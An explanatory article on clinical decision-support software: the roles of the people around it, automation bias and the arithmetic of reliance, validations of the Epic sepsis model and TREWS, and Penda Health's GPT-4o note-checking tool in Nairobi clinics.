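# Clinical decision-support systems for diagnosis and treatment: who operates them, who is affected, and how explanations reach patients

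## How the tools work and who stands in which role

A clinical decision-support system is software that takes a patient's data and gives a clinician a warning, a likely diagnosis or a suggested treatment. Hospitals use these systems to catch prescribing errors, identify patients whose condition may be getting worse and read scans. Some newer systems comment on a doctor's notes. In most of these uses, the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. That decision affects the patient, who often sees neither the output nor any explanation of it and sometimes does not know that software was involved.

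### One patient's data

The article *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes an ordinary case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a new patient with chest pain. She takes a history, examines him and gathers blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Then, following the department's guideline, she consults a newly acquired AI system for chest pain.

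Suppose a doctor types up the patient's history, a nurse enters the pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory's computer sends the blood results. Some tools draw all of this from the electronic record automatically, while others need a clinician to fill in a form or paste in a note. Either way, the tool works from what was recorded, so if nobody wrote down that the patient's pain spread to the left arm, the tool can't take it into account.

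The model, the part of the software that computes an output from the inputs, then produces a 3% probability of a heart attack. The doctor may never see that figure. Someone has already set a cut-off of 5%, so her screen shows "low risk", perhaps with a short list of the entries that lowered the score most. She weighs this against what she saw at the bedside and either follows the output or overrides it. She may then tell the patient that his tests look reassuring and that he can go home.

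Each step between the tool and the patient loses information. A probability becomes a category, the doctor uses the category to choose a plan, and she explains the plan in a sentence or two of everyday language. If the patient asks why he is going home, she gives her reasons but may not mention the tool.

### Four kinds of tool

How much the doctor could pass on depends partly on the kind of software in front of her.

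The simplest tools apply fixed rules that people wrote. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a warning appears. The rule is also the explanation, and a clinician can check it in seconds. But because the rule is fixed, the warning appears even if the patient took amoxicillin last year without trouble.

A risk score combines many inputs into one number, giving each a weight that developers estimated from past patients' records. A doctor can add up a short score on paper, but not one with hundreds of inputs. The cut-off is a separate choice from the score, and lowering it catches more true cases but produces more false alarms.

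Image-reading tools take an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide and return a finding, a score or a mark on the picture. Most are neural networks, models with very many internal settings that developers tune on labelled examples, so there is no written rule to look up. A common form of explanation is a coloured overlay on the regions that most affected the output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a map of active pixels is not enough to show this. For instance, an overlay on the right side of the chest does not show whether the model responded to a collapsed lung or to the drain a surgeon had already put in to treat it.

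Large language models, which are trained on text, can read untidy, free-form notes, write advice in ordinary language and answer a clinician's follow-up questions. Their explanations read well, but the model generates them in the same way as it generates the advice, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what led to the output. Vendors, the companies that build or supply these tools, also combine different kinds of tools, for example by feeding a finding from an image-reading tool into a risk score.

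In the 1970s, physicians could already request explanations from MYCIN, a rule-based program that identified bacteria and recommended antibiotics. When the program prompted them for a fact, they could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how they could also type HOW to trace a conclusion to earlier rules or to their own answers.

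### Six roles

MYCIN's explanations were for the physician at the keyboard, but other people also have a stake in a tool's output and need different things from it. To account for this, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, identified six roles that a person or organisation can hold in relation to a machine learning system, and one person can hold several. The paper applies these roles to six scenarios, including a loan application, a bail hearing and a doctor using software for diagnosis and treatment planning.

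| Role | Definition | Who holds it in the medical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds the system or owns the rights in it | The software company and its staff, with any clinicians and researchers who helped |
| Operator | Gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs | Medical professionals |
| Executor | Makes the decision that the output informs | Medical professionals, the patient, or both |
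| Decision-subject | Bears the effects of the decision | The patient |
| Data-subject | Supplied personal data that creators used for training | Other patients and participants in studies |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | Professional authorities, such as the UK's General Medical Council |

Most of this applies directly to the emergency department. The vendor is the main creator. The doctor is the operator, although the nurse and the laboratory also supplied inputs. The man with chest pain is the decision-subject, and he also becomes a data-subject if the vendor later trains a new version on his record.

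The executor is harder to identify. Tomsett and colleagues give the role to both the doctor and the patient, and say in a footnote that they debated it. The doctor chooses among treatment options in light of the system's advice, and an examiner would hold her responsible for the choice. But the patient ultimately decides on his own treatment. If he is a child, or an adult who cannot decide, a parent, guardian or attorney may take his place.

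Part of the disagreement goes away if diagnosis and treatment are separate decisions. The patient has no say in whether "low risk" is the right reading of his blood tests, but he can then refuse admission or ask to stay. So the doctor alone is the executor for the diagnosis, while he and the patient share that role for the treatment.

Whether a patient counts as an executor affects what he should be told and when. In the scheme, a decision-subject who is not an executor wants to know the reasons for a decision out of curiosity, or to challenge or change it. An executor needs an explanation earlier, because it may alter the decision. A patient who is an executor therefore has a reason to hear about the output before he agrees to anything. He depends on the operator for this, and Tomsett and colleagues note that an operator may pass on everything or only a summary.

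Examiners who investigate a case, perhaps two years later, need to know what the doctor's screen showed at the time. The system must therefore either store its outputs with their explanations or be able to regenerate the original explanation exactly. Regenerating it may be difficult or expensive if the vendor has since updated the model.

The scheme has no separate role for the hospital, although in the chest-pain case the hospital bought the tool and its department wrote the guideline that the doctor followed in using it. Hospitals commonly also decide which patients a tool covers, what the cut-off is and whether an alert interrupts the clinician or appears in a side panel. Some of this work fits the creator role, since Tomsett and colleagues count deployment and maintenance as parts of creation. Some looks more like an executor's work. In their loan scenario, the employee who deals with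 the applicant is only an operator, and the senior staff who set the decision rules are the executors. By the same reasoning, a hospital that instructs doctors to discharge every "low risk" patient has made much of the decision before any patient arrives, and more of it than a hospital that leaves doctors free to disagree with the tool. A hospital that audits the tool's results is also an examiner, partly of its own earlier choices.

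### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish between *explanation*, *transparency* and *interpretability*, which people often use interchangeably. An explanation is information that a system provides about the cause of, and reason for, a particular output. Transparency is the degree to which the system provides information about its internal workings or structure and its training data. Interpretability is the degree to which a person gains, and can use, the information from explanations and transparency.

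If the chest-pain tool displays "low risk, mainly because troponin is normal", that message is an explanation. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If the vendor's leaflet also states that few patients in the training data were under 40, that disclosure is transparency. A doctor could combine the two and decide to be wary of the output for a 32-year-old man, while her patient might learn nothing useful from the same screen and leaflet. Interpretability on this definition depends on both the system and the person reading its output, so a vendor cannot establish it once for all users. Independent review in US device law, meaning a clinician's own check of the basis for a recommendation, depends on something close to this kind of interpretability.

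People in different roles need different mixes of explanation and transparency. Operators and executors mainly need explanations, though an operator may need some transparency to give the system suitable inputs. Data-subjects never see outputs, so only transparency can help them. Examiners need both. Orgad and colleagues similarly distinguish clinicians, who need the features behind a single diagnosis to justify it, from policymakers, who rely on summaries of how a whole system behaves.

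A tool can also give a wrong explanation for a correct output, or a reasonable-sounding one for a wrong output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that explanations may oversimplify or misdescribe what produced an output, and can lead people to follow outputs too often or too seldom.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong output, for example when a doctor discharges a man with a heart attack because the software showed "low risk". An error of omission is missing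 a problem because no warning appeared, for example when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination that the prescribing software failed to flag.

Clinicians sometimes accept a system's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read ECGs with mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time make this bias more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system reports a case as normal.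 Most of these conditions apply when a clinician receives a "low risk" result late at night in a crowded emergency department.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success in reducing automation bias by training users about it, prompting them to verify the advice, or deliberately exposing them to software failures. Some participants in experiments followed automated advice even after opening information sufficient to show that it was wrong.

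Constant suspicion would be no better, since doctors would reject good advice. Researchers hope for appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may have little trust in the chest-pain tool and still follow it because the guideline requires her to.

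Reliance is hard to measure because a doctor may agree with a tool without having relied on it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a pulled muscle before opening the tool, the tool then shows "low risk", and the patient is in fact having a heart attack. An older scoring method counts this as over-reliance, although the tool didn't change the diagnosis, while a newer method excludes the case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the principle behind the newer method, which is that reliance can't be inferred from a final decision if the person's first decision already matched the advice. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to decide before seeing the output and then let them revise their decision. Hospitals seldom record a clinician's opinion before the output appears, so their logs of accepted and overridden alerts are weaker evidence of reliance than they appear. The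 experiments are also limited, because 20 of the 22 recruited people without relevant expertise.

### When a clinician improves on the system

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient, a clinician can follow a right output, override a wrong one, follow a wrong one or override a right one. The final decision is correct in the first two cases and wrong in the other two. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use these four outcomes to separate how people respond to a system from how good the final decisions are.

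Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *w* the share of its right outputs that clinicians override, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that they override. Correct decisions come from the right outputs they follow, *p*(1 − *w*), and from the wrong outputs they override, (1 − *p*)*c*. Adding the two gives the joint accuracy:

**joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*c***

If a system is right for 90% of 1,000 patients, and clinicians override 10% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, they would override 90 right outputs and 40 wrong ones. They would follow the remaining 810 right outputs and 60 wrong ones.

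| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System right (900 patients) | 810 correct decisions | 90 wrong decisions |
| System wrong (100 patients) | 60 wrong decisions | 40 correct decisions |

The clinicians are four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, so they can tell the two apart to some extent. But they make 850 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.85, while the system alone would have reached 0.90. They correct 40 wrong outputs but override 90 right ones, because the system produces nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

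Clinician and system together match the system alone when rescued and spoiled decisions balance:

**(1 − *p*)*c* = *pw***

Clinicians do better than the system when the left side is larger, a condition that Schoeffer and colleagues prove in their own notation. They break even when *c*/*w* = *p*/(1 − *p*). To match a system that is right 70% of the time, they need to be a little over twice as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. They need to be nine times as likely if the system is right 90% of the time, and ninety-nine times if it is right 99% of the time. In the example, they could break even by catching 90% of the system's errors instead of 40%, or by overriding about 4.4% of its correct outputs instead of 10%. Clinicians who override a fifth or more of a 90% system's outputs cannot beat it, because only a tenth of the outputs are wrong and so at least half of the overrides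 must be mistaken.

People sometimes fail to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues on a prediction task outside medicine, in which the system was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw a fixed explanation with each output were right 61.5% of the time. The reanalysis implies that they overrode roughly 15% of the right outputs and 13% of the wrong ones, so their overrides were no better than random.

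A single accuracy figure does not show such differences. Clinicians who caught none of the system's 100 errors and overrode 50 of its right outputs would also score 0.85, but they would need quite different help from the clinicians in the table. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to right and wrong outputs separately. Small samples can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a system is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who follows seven of the ten outputs at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the system.

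The formula compares the pair with the system alone, but a hospital may care more about how the pair compares with the doctors alone. If the same doctors would have been right 80% of the time without the tool, 0.85 is an improvement for their patients. The formula also treats *p*, *w* and *c* as independent, which they probably are not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so *c* may fall as *p* rises. With more than two options, overriding a wrong output no longer guarantees a right decision, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

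The formula also gives every error the same weight. Suppose that all 40 rescued decisions in the table were heart attacks that the tool had labelled "low risk", and that all 90 spoiled ones were healthy people whom the doctors admitted for a night. The doctors lowered the accuracy, but they did more good than harm if missing a heart attack is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, which few people would dispute. If instead the rescued decisions were unnecessary admissions and the spoiled ones were missed heart attacks, the doctors did far more harm than the drop from 0.90 to 0.85 suggests.

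Finally, the arithmetic requires a right answer, and for treatment that answer may depend on the patient. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a terminally ill patient, for whom the best option depends on how he weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. If he declines the treatment the system recommended, a tally of overrides could count his reasonable choice as a mistake.

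## A sepsis alert supplied by a records vendor

Sepsis alert software checks every patient's record in the background, without a clinician requesting it, and shows a warning when a patient's score crosses a cut-off. The most closely studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

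Sepsis is an overwhelming immune reaction to an infection, which can damage tissue, shut down organs and kill. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* (2026). Early treatment improves survival, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in many other illnesses, so a reliable warning a few hours ahead would be very useful.

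### How the score worked

Version 1 of the model was a logistic regression that used a weighted sum of items in the record to produce a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. The inputs included demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication, all supplied by nurses, doctors and laboratories through their ordinary record-keeping. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes.

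Each hospital chose what happened after the score was calculated. In two public emergency departments in Houston, a pop-up interrupted physicians and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, the cut-off Epic recommended (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Other hospitals have used cut-offs of 5 or 8.

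The model was proprietary, so outsiders could learn little about it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic gives its customers the full details of how it developed version 2 but does not publish them. HealthDay quoted critics of version 1 on the "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" that accompany such products. Even a hospital that read those documents had to test the model to learn how it would perform on its own patients.

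### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). MedCity News (2021) wrongly reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time.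 The AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of where a hospital sets the cut-off.

At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 other patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all septic patients. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 septic patients it flagged, so the alert could have improved on usual care for about one flagged patient in 38. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

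### Why most of the alerts were false

Two rates describe the model at this cut-off. Its sensitivity, the share of septic patients whom it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it left alone, was 83%, which follows from the paper's counts. For 1,000 admissions, of whom 70 have sepsis, these rates give:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
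| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 23 out of 181, or 13%. (The unrounded counts give 22 true alerts, 159 false ones and a value of 12%.) In general:

**positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))**

Much of this result is due to prevalence, also called the base rate, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Patients without sepsis outnumber septic patients by 13 to 1, so wrongly flagging 17% of them produces far more alerts than correctly flagging 33% of the septic patients. Even if the model had caught all 70 septic patients at the same specificity, the 158 false alerts would have remained and only 31% of alerts would have been correct. If half of all admissions had sepsis, about two-thirds of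 the original model's alerts would have been correct.

A patient's chance of sepsis was 7% overall, about 13% with an alert and just under 6% without one, so neither result gave a clinician much reason to change a plan.

Suppose a nurse answers every alert. With about seven false alerts for each true one, there is a slightly better than even chance that her first five are all false. The sixth looks the same, and even if it is right, it may well concern a patient she is already treating. She learns that checking takes time and rarely changes anything, so she starts to close the pop-ups unread. This is alert fatigue, an awkward form of under-reliance because each dismissal is probably correct. Staff who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time, but they would fail every patient the tool could have helped and might face a negligence claim over one of them.

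STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026) reports that doctors stopped paying attention to the Epic alerts and that some hospitals turned them off. A hospital can raise the cut-off, but then the model misses more than 47 of the 70 sepsis cases. It can also silence repeat alerts for a few hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

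### Epic's reply, and the problem of timing

Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed a more favourable study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. That study was a randomised quality-improvement project on the speed of antibiotic treatment in an emergency department, and the warning went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. A mediocre score may do more good when a hospital assigns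 someone to act on it.

A more serious criticism was that version 1 seemed to predict what doctors already believed. It used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score rose when a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults that tested for this. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when the researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment began.

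The Houston results were similar. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency encounters in 2023. In half of the 2,253 encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis began. The apparent accuracy also depended on the time window, with 31.4% of alerts correct if sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted, but 7.6% if it had to occur within six hours after the alert, when a warning would be most useful.

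### What Epic changed

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Documents that STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also began to recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Version 2 replaced the weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. This kind of model usually predicts better, but clinicians can't read it as a list of weights.

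The largest test so far covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, let version 2 trigger the alerts while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Version 2 had higher AUROCs at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its AUROCs were still fairly high, at 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

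To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each that would catch 60% of septic encounters:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off that catches 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

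The model ranked patients by sepsis risk most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. The cut-offs differ even more between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

The figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study left out patients who became septic during that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of septic encounters, so the cut-off of 14 caught about 42% of all septic encounters. The study's definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge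 this, though the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the circularity by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and then ran it on 198,494 later ones. At a balanced cut-off, it caught 82% of septic patients with a median of 3.4 hours' warning, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of the flags were correct. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, 6.8% and 5.9% of flags were correct. No cut-off raised the share of correct flags above 50%.

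These differences support local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on its output. The University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The case for local validation is stronger for version 2, because local training gives each hospital a slightly different model that other hospitals' results do not describe exactly. Yet Wong, Currey and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without such a test. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

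### TREWS and the question of saved lives

Catching sepsis early matters only if patients do better as a result, and none of these validations measured whether they did. Adams and colleagues tried to measure this for a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, using records from five hospitals. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, and the company Bayesian Health now sells it.

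Septic patients flagged by TREWS had 18.7% lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no clinician did, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The first antibiotic order also came nearly two hours sooner, according to AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the groups differed only in how quickly staff responded. A quick response may be a sign of other things that keep patients alive. Freethink gives the example of a small or overwhelmed care team, which would answer alerts late and also give worse care generally. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 flagged septic patients are split equally between calm and busy shifts, that 10% die on calm shifts and 16% on busy ones, and that the alert has no effect on anyone. If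 staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on calm shifts and 40% on busy ones, 72 of the 600 patients with a prompt response die (12%), compared with 58 of the other 400 (14.5%). Mortality is 17% lower in the prompt group only because more of its patients were treated on calm shifts.

Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also differ from those whose alerts were not. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because she already suspected sepsis and was about to treat it, while a patient with unusual symptoms may wait longer and be harder to treat. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which makes their result more credible than a raw comparison. But adjustment cannot remove differences that the record does not capture, and the researchers described the result as an association, not a cause.

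A trial that assigned the alert at random would give stronger evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies had measured the effects of machine-learning alerts on real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show that fewer patients die. For the Epic model, Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. They distrust it, partly because a hospital that looks harder for sepsis finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

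In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag for sale. Software that warns of a time-critical condition may need such clearance under US law. The agency judged the flag substantially equivalent to a sepsis tool already on the market, which is a lower standard than proof that it improves survival. According to the FDA's *510(k) Summary*, the supporting study covered 7,732 encounters, 233 of them septic, at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of the septic encounters within 24 hours of onset and did not flag 89.5% of the others. It missed one of its targets because the lower end of the confidence interval for the percentage of septic encounters flagged did not exceed 80%, but the FDA cleared it based on its overall performance.

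Only 221 of the Bayesian Health device's 1,895 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 11.7%. Epic's version 1 had nearly the same value at Michigan, 12%, but the two tools are not equally good. Positive predictive value means little without prevalence and sensitivity, and both differed here. Sepsis was less than half as common in the Bayesian Health study, and the device caught more than twice the share of septic patients. One patient could also set off several of its flags.

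### What patients were told

Clinicians who use the cleared device can open a summary of the factors that may have contributed to a flag. The FDA document lists licensed healthcare professionals as the intended users, and the Houston pop-up also went to physicians and nurses. Neither tool had a screen for patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues and Ostermayer and colleagues do not describe anyone telling a patient about a score or an alert. Their ethics boards waived consent for the researchers' use of the records, but this did not settle what a doctor should tell a patient.

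At Michigan, version 2 calculated a median of 93 scores per patient. A patient whose score crossed the cut-off might have noticed only that a nurse came back to take more blood or start a drip, while a septic patient whose score stayed low would have seen no sign of the program. A doctor could have told a flagged patient in one sentence that a program had flagged their record, that most such flags are false alarms, and that a test would help show whether this was one.

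## A language model that checks clinic notes in Nairobi

AI Consult is a decision-support tool that runs inside the electronic records of Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. It uses a large language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit and comment on what she has written, ordered or prescribed, whereas the sepsis alerts estimated a patient's risk from data in the record.

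Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present. The clinical officer operates AI Consult, types most of what the model receives and makes the final decisions.

### Why Penda replaced the first version

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the simpler software that Penda used before AI Consult. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added fixed rules to its records to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other quality programmes, the rules helped to raise adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, but many conditions weren't covered. In February 2024, Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which could comment on any case. An officer pressed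 a button, chose a type of feedback and received written comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

This design's weakness was that officers had to ask for help. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, 2026). Officers tended to press the button for complex or unclear cases and skip it when a case looked familiar. An officer who is confident and wrong therefore gets no help, and the researchers recommended looking for designs that don't depend on a request.

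In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which an officer had requested the longest form of feedback. The officer made no changes in response in 62% of these visits. In 362 visits, about a quarter of the total, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model's advice about it was helpful.

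### What happens when an officer leaves a field

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. When an officer types in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and then moves to another part of the screen, the software sends GPT-4o everything documented so far except the patient's identity. It also sends a fixed prompt containing a description of Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good responses. GPT-4o responds in under three seconds on average with a colour, a reason for the colour and an action for the officer to consider.

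Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her entry, which sets off a new check, or leave it as it is.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with her stethoscope and heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The reason on her screen was useful because she could check it against the patient in seconds, whether or not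 it accurately described how the model produced the warning.

Penda tried several triggers before it settled on this one. If the check runs too early, the model flags problems in notes that the officer has not finished. Penda first considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient, and they found it uncomfortable to take it back. Testing also revealed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert.

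Penda set the alert thresholds mostly by describing in the prompt what deserved each colour, whereas a hospital can change a sepsis cut-off by changing a number. Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert because officers can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history also produced red alerts at first. Those details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting all of them would have changed the officers' way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the standard. It added the green tick after noticing that officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

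Penda used the compulsory pop-up only for red alerts because they were the most likely to be correct and to concern serious harm, and so could justify interrupting the officer. A death early in the rollout shows why officers need to see these alerts. Red alerts did not always display reliably at the time, and the model produced several for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The infant died. Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements, so Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer had seen the alerts.

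### The 2025 rollout study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who judged the results.

Those physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They marked each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, counting a 1 or 2 as an error. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

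These are relative reductions. The study also reports that one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9, which implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 34% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians who reviewed the visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error at all. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a difference than to have created one.

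At first, in February, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda could see part of the reason because the software also checked the other group's notes without displaying the results. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red result still in place, so officers who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than officers who did not. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

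The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. The study did not test whether they would keep this skill, or lose some of their earlier ones, if Penda took the tool away.

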